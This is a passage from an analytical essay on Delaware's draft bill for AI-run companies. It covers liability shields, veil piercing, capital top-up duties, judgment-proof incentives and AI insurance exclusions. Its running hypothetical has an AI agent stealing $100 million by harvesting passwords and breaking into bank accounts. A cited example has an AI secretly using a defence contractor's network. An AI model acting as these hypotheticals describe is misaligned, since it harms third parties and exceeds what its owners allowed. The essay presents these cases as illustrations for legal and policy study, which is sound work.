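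The bill's timing is also awkward. The act would expire 36 months after enactment, so if the sandbox took the full six months allowed to open, its 30 months would end just as the act expired. The rules on keeping records and paying late claims would be useful only if they remained in force after that. The committee's final report would be due within six months after the last test, so it could arrive after legislators had to decide whether to extend the law.

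### Accountability, fees and secrecy

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming and that a ban would fail. If the United States provides no legal way to conduct it, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous systems beyond the reach of any court. Giving an AI agent a legal form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, made a similar point in June 2026. He cited Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to stock trading platforms and said that no clear party was accountable when such agents went wrong.

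The argument is convincing for an agent that has no identifiable owner. But in the $100 million case, the deployer and Morgan Stanley are already defined targets. The people nobody can find run their agents anonymously, and they are unlikely to apply to a programme that requires their names, criminal records and proof of capital. The better argument for the sandbox is that watching a few AI-run companies for two years would give legislators evidence to use when they must someday write rules for them.

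Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that a firm would take part to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. "It's like any limited liability company", he said. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a well-developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

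Delaware also has money at stake. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The sandbox itself would add little, because each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 20,000 of them would increase that $2 billion by only about 1 percent, and the application fee may only cover costs. The benefit would come if the AIC became a permanent part of Delaware law, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes will happen if the tests go well. LoPucki worried about this kind of competition for registrations, although Delaware's draft at least requires a known owner.

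Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the two people who argued for the plan in public are the secretary of state, who would run it, and the founder of Norm Ai, the firm leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. The secretary would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, administer the sandbox and set the minimum capital. These roles are a good reason to want outsiders to be able to check the results, though they don't make the two advocates' arguments wrong.

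Outsiders would have trouble seeing what participants submit to the state, because it is not a public record under section 8011, and section 8002(h) binds committee members to confidentiality. Officials could share the material with other agencies and with grand juries, but a journalist could not obtain it under Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez nevertheless describe the sandbox as a way to pilot agentic commerce "in daylight". An injured person who sued could presumably still demand the original logs from the AIC, since the draft does not make them privileged. But that person would have no easy way to learn before suing that the same agent had caused earlier trouble.

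On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into the initiative's "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". TechSpot reports that Comer fears the plan could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions, and that he warned in the letter of federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. In April, Meyer had replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox after the billionaire Mark Cuban called on a state to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency.

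No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn said it was still a draft. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects the General Assembly to take it up in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of the members of each house to vote for it if it is to pass.

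## Whether company law would let the shield hold

When the AIC's agent robbed the manufacturer in the earlier example, the company owned $3 million and owed other creditors $1.5 million. The manufacturer can collect the rest of its $100 million only from someone outside the company, most obviously the member. According to Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton questioned on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want a company that protects the owners of Skynet, the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

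The answer to Lipton's question depends partly on the wording of the draft and partly on general company law, which gives creditors several ways to recover money from a company's owner.

### How courts pierce the veil

In veil piercing, a court sets aside limited liability and makes a company's owners pay its debts. The test varies between states, but a claimant usually has to show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and that treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice.

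Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Refuses to Pierce Veil of LLC* (2022) lists the factors that Delaware judges consider before piercing the veil. They ask whether the company had adequate capital for what it undertook, was solvent and observed corporate formalities, whether the dominant owner siphoned off its money, and whether it was generally a façade for that owner. The judge in that case called veil piercing "a tough thing to plead and a tougher thing to get". Claims that survive an early motion to dismiss tend to include detailed allegations of fraud or some other serious wrong, according to Today's General Counsel's *Managing Risks of Veil Piercing Liability*. An unpaid debt alone is not enough, because every creditor who wants to pierce the veil has one.

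In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of cases overall, with a rate of about 42 percent in contract cases but only 31 percent in tort cases. The lower rate in tort cases is surprising because people who make contracts with a company can protect themselves, while its tort victims usually can't. According to JD Supra's *Operation Delaware*, the Court of Chancery held in *Cornell Glasgow v. Nichols* that creditors could not pierce the veil merely because the parties had divided the risk unequally. A business that wants more protection can ask the owner for a guarantee. This reason for upholding the veil does not apply to the robbed manufacturer, which had no chance to negotiate any protection.

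Some lawyers would make piercing even harder. Widener Law's *On My Mind* points out that a parent company always controls its subsidiary, so proof of control is little evidence of abuse. It proposes replacing veil piercing for Delaware LLCs with a test of fraud or illegality. MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* also calls for a separate test for LLCs, and notes that the other traditional piercing factors often serve as proxies for fraud.

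### Ten taxi companies

A claimant may also try to hold sister companies, which have the same owner, liable. The best-known American case is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. In 1962 a taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky in New York. Seon had two cabs and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance on each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. Walkovszky alleged that the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and sued all ten as well as Carlton.

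In 1966 New York's highest court held, by five votes to two, that the complaint did not state a valid claim against Carlton. The court reasoned that if the ten companies were fragments of one business, the larger business might be liable, but not its shareholders. To reach Carlton, Walkovszky had to allege that Carlton was carrying on the business personally, for instance by moving his own money in and out of the companies as he pleased. The majority thought that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Kenneth Keating, dissenting, would have held active shareholders liable if they had set up a company with too little money to pay for accidents that were certain to happen. Walkovszky later amended his complaint to allege that the owners were doing business as individuals, and the courts let it proceed.

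A deployer could copy Carlton by splitting its trading among ten AICs with $3 million each, all run by copies of the same agent on the same servers. If a court treated them as one enterprise, the manufacturer could claim against all $30 million, though still not against the owner. The draft's liability shield protects only the member, so it would not block this claim. But courts disagree about enterprise liability. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2008 that affiliated companies do not owe one another's debts merely because they operate as a single business. Delaware's sandbox committee could prevent the split by refusing to approve the extra AICs.

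If an AIC held the minimum capital set by the secretary of state, its member could argue, as Carlton did, that the company had done what the law required. The argument would be weaker in Delaware, because the draft separately requires "sufficient capital" for the company's business.

### When the owner is liable for its own acts

A claimant can sue a company's owner without asking the court to disregard the company, for example by arguing that the company was the owner's agent in the legal sense. The claimant does not have to prove fraud, but ownership alone does not prove agency. The claimant normally has to show that the owner directed the company in the matter that led to the claim.

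The other method is to show that the owner itself did something wrong. A shareholder who carelessly drives the company's van into a pedestrian is liable as the driver, and owning shares is no defence.

The US Supreme Court applied this principle to a parent company in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant in Michigan. The plant badly polluted the soil and groundwater, and the federal government sued to recover the cleanup costs under a statute that makes whoever "operated" a polluting facility pay.

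The justices unanimously held that CPC would owe the subsidiary's share only if a court could pierce the veil, but that it would owe its own share if it had itself operated the plant. Operating the plant meant managing or directing operations specifically related to pollution. Ordinary supervision of a subsidiary, such as approving budgets, was not enough. Courts should presume that someone with posts at both companies was acting for the subsidiary when running its plant. But G.R.D. Williams, a CPC employee with no post at the subsidiary, had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental affairs, so the Court sent the case back for a closer look at what Williams had done.

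That presumption would rarely help the owner of an AIC. An AIC may have no human staff, so an engineer who retrains its agent probably works for the member and holds no post at the AIC. The draft also requires the member to keep a signed record of every action it takes (section 81-404), which would give the manufacturer evidence of who changed what. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), which reproduces an abstract of a law article, notes that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders who can be legally questioned, prosecuted and replaced. For an AIC, a court would have to look for those people at the member.

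*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it does not decide who is liable for a theft, but ordinary tort law similarly holds people liable for their own carelessness. The draft preserves that rule in section 81-302(c), under which membership does not prevent other laws from imposing liability on a person "because of the person's conduct". Forming an AIC would therefore not defeat a negligence claim against a deployer who gave the agent open access to the internet and never monitored it.

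### What section 81-303 protects

The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as giving owners the same kind of limited liability as a more traditional company. That fairly describes subsection (a) of section 81-303, under which the AIC's debts are solely its own and the member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". The later subsections differ from ordinary company law, and not always in the owner's favour.

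Under subsection (b), an AIC's failure to observe formalities is not by itself a ground for making the member pay. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, suggests that the member keeps its shield only if the AIC has adequate capital, logs its agent's activity and discloses its status to counterparties. The draft requires all three, but section 81-303 makes only adequate capital a condition of protection, and that condition applies only to subsection (c).

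If the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the act, subsection (c) protects the member from claims over that act that rest only on agency law or on the argument that the AIC was the member's "instrumentality". The ban on agency claims is the more valuable protection. A claim that the AIC was a mere instrument of its owner would probably fail anyway, because Delaware courts normally require fraud or injustice as well as control. An agency claim does not need that extra proof, and it is the claim the manufacturer would most want to bring against a careful owner. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register of AI agents that would use limited liability as an incentive and veil piercing as a backstop for enforcement. Delaware's draft offers a similar incentive but narrows the grounds for veil piercing.

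If the AIC had too little capital when the agent stole the money, the member would lose this protection. The member would not automatically owe the debt, because subsection (a) would still apply and the manufacturer would have to prove an instrumentality or agency claim. A judge might infer from the words "even if the AIC is adequately capitalized", which introduce subsection (d), that the member of an undercapitalized AIC is automatically liable, but no provision imposes that liability.

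A dispute about the $3 million would probably depend on the requirement of "sufficient capital". With the monitor from the earlier example, the expected loss from theft was $1,000. The AIC's $3 million would cover that 3,000 times over, but only 3 percent of the actual theft. The draft does not specify whether a court should compare the capital with the expected loss or the actual loss. After a theft, a jury will find it much more natural to use the actual loss.

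Subsection (d) makes the member liable in two situations even if the AIC had enough capital. The first is when the member used the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". Section 81-102(29) defines "willful" to cover someone who "knew or should have known" that their conduct was of a kind the law prohibits. So a member who tells its agent to place fake orders that move a share price could be liable even if it thought this was legal.

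In the $100 million case, the member told the agent only to make money. The manufacturer could argue that the agent should have known stealing was illegal, that the violation was therefore wilful, and that the member had used the AIC to commit it. If courts accepted this, subsection (d) would remove the shield for almost every serious crime an agent committed. But people do not ordinarily "use" a company to commit a theft they neither wanted nor knew about. The broad definition of "willful" lowers the standard for knowing that conduct is illegal, but the member must still have used the company for that conduct.

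The second situation seems more dangerous for the member. The member is liable if it "caused or allowed" the AIC to conduct business that it "knew or should have known" was outside the AIC's statement of purpose. Breaking into bank accounts is outside any permissible purpose, since the purpose must be lawful. The agent must document its actions, and the member may read every record. If the log showed the agent collecting stolen passwords for three days before the theft, the manufacturer could argue that the member would have known if it had looked. The Innovation Attorney asks whether the log might become the evidence that defeats the shield. A member would answer that theft is not "business", or that nobody can read millions of entries in three days. The second answer would be stronger if the member had installed an automatic monitor.

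It is also unclear whether courts in other states would apply these rules. Section 81-104 makes Delaware law govern the member's liability for the AIC's debts, and American courts usually follow the law of the state where a company was formed. But the manufacturer never agreed to sue in the Court of Chancery, so it could probably sue in its home state. The Innovation Attorney notes that scholars have begun to ask whether a court would follow Delaware law when one of its own state's residents has a claim against a company in which no human makes the decisions.

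### The duty to top up

The most serious threat to the shield comes from two sections on capital contributions rather than liability for harm. Section 81-402(b) requires the member to make further capital contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member is liable to the AIC for those contributions, and a creditor may enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf. The amount due depends on the AIC's liabilities, including contingent ones, and on the minimum capital amount, which was $1 million in the example.

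Before the theft, the AIC needed a little over $2.5 million and had $3 million. Once a court orders it to pay the manufacturer $100 million, its liabilities rise to $101.5 million and it needs a little over $102.5 million, leaving it $99.5 million short. Read literally, the draft obliges the member to contribute that sum and lets the manufacturer, now a creditor, sue to enforce the obligation. The AIC could then pay all its creditors, but the member would have paid almost the whole judgment.

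The duty might arise even earlier, while the claim is still in dispute. American courts often value such a contingent liability by multiplying its amount by the chance that it falls due. If the manufacturer had a 60 percent chance of winning, its claim would add $60 million to the AIC's liabilities, and the shortfall would already be $59.5 million.

The owner of an ordinary LLC does not face this danger. Creditors can sometimes enforce an owner's promise to put in a fixed sum, but the owner does not have to keep adding money whenever the company's debts exceed its assets, which would be close to unlimited liability.

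The member has several replies. Subsection (a) of section 81-303 protects it from owing the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and forcing it to contribute $99.5 million so that the AIC can pay the manufacturer looks like making it owe those debts indirectly. Subsection (c) tests the AIC's capital at the time of the agent's act, a test that would have little point if every later judgment obliged the member to add capital. If the AIC lacks capital, a creditor can ask a court to dissolve it, which suggests that the drafters may have expected an underfunded company to close.

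The member could also dissolve the AIC as soon as it learned of the theft. For many claims against a dissolved AIC, section 81-604(d) limits the member's total liability to the assets the company distributed to the member after dissolution. If it distributed none, the member would owe nothing under that section.

The manufacturer would reply that the duty to contribute arose at the moment of the theft, before dissolution, so the AIC already had a claim against its member for the missing capital. That claim would be an asset, and section 81-602(c) requires a dissolving AIC to gather its assets and pay its debts, so the AIC should collect from the member first. The manufacturer could add that sections 81-402 and 81-403 are specific and use the word "must", while the phrase "by way of contribution" is standard language from company statutes that contain no duty to top up capital.

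The manufacturer has the stronger argument from the text, because its reading gives the creditor's right in section 81-403(c) a practical effect. But the draft's purpose favors the member. The draft's advocates have presented the AIC as a company with a liability shield, and a judge may doubt that the legislature meant one section to remove the shield another had just granted. An owner with substantial assets would be unwise to rely on either outcome.

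Section 81-704 adds to the confusion by requiring an AIC to reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because of its membership. There are exceptions for the member's breaches of fiduciary duty and for improper distributions, but none for failing to top up the capital. If these provisions are taken literally, the manufacturer could force the member to pay $99.5 million into the AIC, and the member could then ask the AIC for the money back. A court would surely refuse to allow this circular payment. A more realistic worry is that the member's legal bills would come out of the same $3 million that the manufacturer is trying to collect.

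Legislators could settle the question by limiting the top-up to the minimum capital amount. The member would then owe at most another $1 million after the theft, and the shield would hold. They could instead state that the duty covers judgments, in which case the AIC would offer its owner little protection from large claims. The current draft has sections that support each reading.

### The developer owns the AIC

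In the first version of the $100 million case, the developer is the AIC's member and has billions of dollars, but the manufacturer collects at most $3 million from the AIC. If the AIC had adequate capital, subsection (c) prevents the manufacturer from treating it as the developer's agent. The developer therefore avoids the liability that even a careful employer would have for an employee's theft.

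The developer remains liable for its own carelessness in training, testing or supervising the model. A product liability claim also survives in principle, because it depends on the developer having made the model. The developer might reply that it never put a product on the market, because it supplied the model only to its own company. The developer also faces the disputed duty to contribute $99.5 million. If the manufacturer wins that dispute, the developer must pay even if it was not careless and its model was not defective.

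A sensible developer would therefore put another company between itself and the AIC. Suppose it forms an LLC with $5 million to serve as the member. The manufacturer could collect the AIC's $3 million and perhaps the LLC's $5 million, but the duty to top up would not pass to the developer. The sandbox committee might object, because an applicant must prove that it, too, is adequately capitalised. Subsection (c) protects only "the member", so the developer, one level higher, would have only ordinary limited liability, and the manufacturer could still try to pierce the LLC's veil or argue that both companies were the developer's agents.

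### An outside deployer owns the AIC

In the second version, an unrelated deployer with $5 million owns the AIC and licenses the model from the developer. The deployer has the same protections and exposure as any other member. The developer is not a member, so section 81-303 does not protect it. The manufacturer can sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product, just as it could if the deployer had run the agent without an AIC.

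Those claims still have the same weaknesses, mainly that the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, a jury can infer that a product was defective if the accident would not normally happen without a defect, even when there is no evidence of the specific fault. Applied to negligence, the doctrine could help a manufacturer that knows the model acted as a criminal would but cannot find the mistake in its training.

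An outside developer might still benefit indirectly from the AIC, because it gives the developer another legal person to blame. Suppose a jury puts 80 percent of the fault for a $100 million loss on the AIC, 15 percent on the deployer and 5 percent on the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $5 million. If there were no AIC and the jury split the whole loss between the two firms in the same 15-to-5 ratio, the developer would owe $25 million. California's ban on the autonomy defence would not prevent this, since it lets defendants show the fault of "any other person or entity", and an AIC is an entity.

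The developer could also argue that the AIC's theft was an intervening cause. The draft's presumption about an agent's intentions helps the manufacturer win against the AIC, but it would also help the developer show that another legal person deliberately chose to steal. The manufacturer would answer that the release was careless because of the risk that such an agent would steal.

### The developer uses an ordinary subsidiary

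In the third version, the developer puts the same $3 million into an ordinary Delaware LLC that uses the agent under human management. The manufacturer can now bring the agency claim that subsection (c) would have barred. It can also try to pierce the veil, arguing that $3 million was too little for a company that ran an autonomous agent on the internet. The attempt to pierce the veil would probably fail, because the developer's control is normal for a parent and nothing suggests the developer used the subsidiary to cheat anyone. The developer's liability for its own carelessness is the same as before.

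An ordinary subsidiary has no statutory minimum capital, no open-ended duty to top up capital and no special liability for allowing business outside a stated purpose. A developer that cared only about its liability might therefore prefer a subsidiary to the AIC as currently drafted. The AIC would protect the developer from an agency claim that may be hard to win, but the developer might then owe the whole judgment. The AIC's appeal would be the legal certainty that an AI may manage the company and the exemptions that the sandbox committee can grant.

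## Who pays when the AI entity cannot

If the AIC in the $100 million case has $3 million and its owner is shielded from liability, the manufacturer bears at least $97 million of the loss. The shield can also make the theft more likely, because an owner with only $3 million at risk has little reason to pay for precautions against a much larger loss.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a party behaves. A party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like one for $30,000, since either would take all it has.

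Suppose an accident would cause harm H, and the party strictly liable for it can lose only its assets K, where K is smaller than H. A precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by d. Society gains from the precaution if c is less than d × H, but the liable party takes it only if c is less than d × K.

Suppose an AI-run entity has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100 million loss, and spending $500,000 on care would cut the chance to 1 percent. The care is worth $1 million to society. An entity with $60 million in assets would reduce its own expected loss by $600,000, so it pays for the care. An entity with $10 million would reduce its expected loss by only $100,000, so it does not, and the break-even point is $50 million in assets.

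Thinly funded entities may also refuse much cheaper precautions. In an earlier example, a $2,000 monitor reduced the expected loss from theft by $9,000. For an AIC with $3 million, the monitor reduces the AIC's own expected loss by only $270. An established business might still buy it to protect its future profits, but a new entity with no customers has few to protect.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, provided courts can tell what proper care is. Under negligence, a party that takes proper care owes nothing. An entity with $30 million that takes no care expects to lose $600,000, and it can avoid that whole loss by spending $500,000 on care. Under strict liability, the same care would save it only $300,000, which is less than the care costs. Strict liability would give the manufacturer a claim against a careful entity, but it may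 also leave fewer entities with a reason to be careful.

Judgment-proof parties also take on too many risky activities. An entity with $10 million in assets that takes no care expects to lose $200,000, so it will go ahead with a deployment it values at $300,000, even though the total expected harm is $2 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

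### Ten entities and one model

The owner of the $60 million entity can weaken the incentive to take care by splitting the entity up. Suppose ten entities with $6 million each do the same work, with the same total risk of one accident. An accident now costs the owner only $6 million, so halving the risk saves $60,000, and the owner stops paying $500,000 for care. Two entities with $30 million each would have been enough, because halving the risk would have saved only $300,000.

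Long before AI, tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries, according to Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. The article also cites a study that found small firms forming unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. That study did not distinguish subsidiaries from independent firms, so it is weaker evidence that large companies were splitting up.

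Borrowing has a similar effect. If the undivided entity borrows half of its $60 million, the owner has only $30 million of its own at stake. A lender with security over the entity's assets also gets paid before the manufacturer.

Suppose all ten entities run the same model, and one defect makes every copy steal $100 million at about the same time. The losses are $1 billion and the entities have $60 million between them, so the victims recover 6 cents on the dollar. Halving a 2 percent chance of such a defect would be worth $10 million to society. A single owner of all ten entities would save only $600,000, so it would again pay for a $500,000 precaution but not a $1 million one. If ten unrelated deployers own the entities, each saves only $60,000, and probably none of them could correct the defect, because the developer trained the model.

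### Zucca's comparison with securitisation

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank combines these problems in *Personhood for AI Entities*. Lawrence Solum, who wrote about AI trustees in 1992, published the paper's abstract in November and highly recommended it (Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). Zucca treats personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care.

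Zucca's first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their activity among many of them, which makes capital requirements for each entity much less effective. Grouping a few units of activity in each entity would not help much, since most of the liability shield would remain. The second concern is that many entities share a model and can fail together, so spreading the risk across them gives little protection and the developer's incentives matter most. Yet Zucca argues that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

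Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank (the originator) makes loans, bundles them and sells investors claims on the repayments. Holders of senior claims get paid first, and they can demand a better price if the loans look bad. In this comparison, the developer is the originator and the victims of AI harm hold the senior claims, but the victims cannot price the risk.

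Regulators make originators keep at least 5 percent of the risk in a securitisation. In the example of the shared defect, the ten deployers cannot pay $940 million of the loss. If the developer had to cover 5 percent of that shortfall, it would owe $47 million. Halving the chance of the defect would save it $470,000 on average, so it would not spend $500,000 to do so, although the precaution would be worth $10 million to society.

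Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm from its defects, presumably because deployers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see. Zucca accepts that the 5 percent securitisation rule serves a different purpose, so the comparison shows how far existing practice is from what efficient care would require, not that the rule is too lax.

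The paper's other benchmark comes from insurance regulation, where some rules require enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability. Such a rule can fail to reward the prevention of rare, shared failures. Suppose a legislature applied it to a developer that would owe $1 billion if its model failed. If a defect had a 2 percent chance of causing that failure each year, the developer would have to hold $1 billion. If the chance were 0.4 percent, the developer would not have to hold anything, because it would already survive the year with 99.6 percent probability. Cutting the chance further, to 0.1 percent, would be worth $3 million a year to society but would not reduce the required capital.

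Zucca would accept limited liability under three conditions. Courts would combine the liability of entities under common control. Developers would be liable for harm from defects in their models and would hold capital to pay for it. Legislators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

Some of these assumptions only partly fit Delaware's draft. Each AIC would need a committee's approval, so it would be hard to create many of them while the sandbox lasts. The fee would be a small obstacle, since ten AICs would pay a total of $10,000 a year and the owner in the example saves $500,000 by giving up precautions. Deployers also give their models different tools and instructions, so one defect might affect only three of the ten entities. But those three would together owe $300 million and have $18 million, which would still cover only 6 cents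 of each dollar owed.

### The older dispute over limited liability

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether limited liability should apply to torts. Tort victims, unlike lenders, cannot bargain for protection in advance. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability against contractual creditors but make shareholders pay tort judgments that the company cannot pay.

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, traces the modern debate to a 1985 article in which Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that limited liability attracts capital and that stock markets need it. LoPucki replies that stock markets worked before limited liability was common, and that attracting capital is no benefit if the investment is profitable only because victims bear some of its costs.

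Easterbrook and Fischel had a better argument against joint and several liability, under which each shareholder can owe the entire debt. Someone with a few hundred dollars in shares could owe billions. Spreading savings across many companies would then increase an investor's risk, and shareholders might have to keep track of one another's wealth.

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed pro rata liability. If a company could not pay $97 million of a judgment, someone with 1 percent of the shares would owe $970,000, however rich or poor the other shareholders were. California had a pro rata rule from 1849 to 1931 without crippling its industry. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test because very large tort claims were rare then.

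Pro rata liability would still be hard to enforce against the shareholders of a large public company. LoPucki notes that enforcement might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and that foreign shareholders might be out of reach. LoPucki would instead make only those who control a company liable without limit, building on a proposal by the law professor Nina Mendelson. Under LoPucki's version, the person in control at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, even if they sold the company before the harm appeared.

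Defenders can also question whether many victims go unpaid, and Hansmann and Kraakman supply some evidence that few do. In 1990 an underwriter at the insurer Aetna estimated that only about 100 claims a year used up the full cover on any of 350,000 business policies. But Hansmann and Kraakman also explain why this figure may be too low. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance, and a victim has a two-thirds chance of winning $150 million in court. Since the firm can pay only $60 million, a trial is worth $40 million to the victim, who would do better to accept a $45 million settlement. The insurer then pays less than the policy limit, so the case isn't counted among those that used up the cover.

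The defenders' best arguments do not apply to an AI entity with a single corporate owner. Nobody trades its shares, the owner has no fellow shareholders to monitor, and pro rata liability would make the owner owe the whole unpaid judgment. Collecting it would take one lawsuit. An owner might respond by putting a thinly funded company between itself and the entity, as the developer did in the last section. LoPucki's rule would deal with this better than a pro rata rule, because it applies to the people in control behind the layers of companies.

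Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, favour limited liability as the starting point for "A-corps", companies that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. They think an A-corp's owner would still lose its stake, and that existing law would hold many owners liable for harm they could have prevented. Making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented, they argue, would deter nothing. Their example is a person who lets an AI improve a slow home internet connection and later learns that the AI had been using a defence contractor's network.

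That argument is persuasive for the home user but weaker for a business, because even an owner that cannot make a deployment safer can decide whether it is worth the risk. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AIs in charge to take precautions to protect their company's money and computing power. But an AI that cares about its company's assets faces the same calculation as any other judgment-proof party. If the A-corp has $6 million, a $100 million judgment threatens only that $6 million.

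Arbel and colleagues' second reason for the shield is that it would encourage people to use A-corps, which would make it easier to find out whose AI did what. They accept that experience might justify wider veil piercing or even unlimited liability. A legislature could get the same information by making registration compulsory, which they think may eventually be prudent.

### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

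A high enough minimum capital requirement would prevent the split in the example. An owner with $60 million could form only one entity if the minimum were $50 million, and that entity would pay for the care, but could form sixty if the minimum were $1 million. The effect of Delaware's minimum would therefore depend on its amount, which nobody has chosen yet.

A high minimum also excludes useful businesses. Suppose a firm with $10 million wants to run a deployment worth $3 million to it, with an expected harm of $2 million. Society would gain from the deployment, but the firm could not meet the $50 million minimum. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that the best minimum is therefore below the full harm an accident could cause. Hansmann and Kraakman add that regulators rarely know enough to choose a good figure for each industry, so minimums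 tend to suit the smallest and safest firms. The taxi companies in *Walkovszky* carried exactly the insurance the law required.

Under compulsory insurance, a firm need not own enough to pay a judgment itself. Full cover for a 2 percent chance of a $100 million loss would cost about $2 million a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses. If the insurer charged half as much to entities that took care, an entity with $10 million could spend $500,000 on precautions and save $1 million in premiums. It would therefore take care even though it could not pay a $100 million judgment. It would be unlikely to buy the policy voluntarily, since nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

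Insurance gives the entity a reason to take care only if the insurer can observe that care. If it can't, the premium is the same for careful and careless entities, and a fully insured entity loses nothing by being careless. An entity with $60 million that would have taken care without insurance might stop once it is insured. Shavell concludes that a capital requirement can be better than compulsory insurance in that situation. Insurers could probably check that a deployer's monitor is running, but they would find it much harder to judge how well a developer had trained a model not to steal.

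Shared defects create another difficulty. An insurer that covers ten entities with unrelated 2 percent risks can expect $20 million in claims in an average year, and will almost never see all ten fail at once. If the entities share a model, the average is still $20 million, but the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then face a $1 billion claim. An insurer without enough money to cover that claim would itself be judgment-proof.

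### What insurers cover in 2026

American insurers are mostly moving away from AI risk. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition of generative AI in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* applies to any trained system that can create "content or responses", including code, so most AI agents would meet it.

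Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. The records covered 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and no state-regulated insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, puts the number of general liability policies with the exclusion in the thousands.

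Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that regulators had approved over 41 percent of the filings and rejected less than 1 percent.

The ISO exclusion would matter if an agent wrecked the manufacturer's machine tools. It matters less for the stolen $100 million, because general liability policies mostly do not cover purely financial losses. For those, a deployer would look to its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) finds that exclusions are spreading to those policies too. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The firm also thinks cyber or property policies may still cover some of a business's own losses from AI failures.

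Fenwick, another law firm, reports that insurers now state expressly whether they cover AI, and that they exclude it more often than they cover it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding express AI cover to their main commercial policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions. Anyone who relies on insurance to make an AI entity able to pay therefore has to explain who would sell the policy. A legislature that made insurance compulsory today might in practice ban many of the entities it meant to regulate, or have to insure them itself.

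### Pooled funds

A fund that pays victims when the responsible entity can't would help the manufacturer more directly. Shavell points to state funds, some financed by motor insurers, for people injured by drivers who cannot pay. An AI fund could collect a levy from every deployer or developer.

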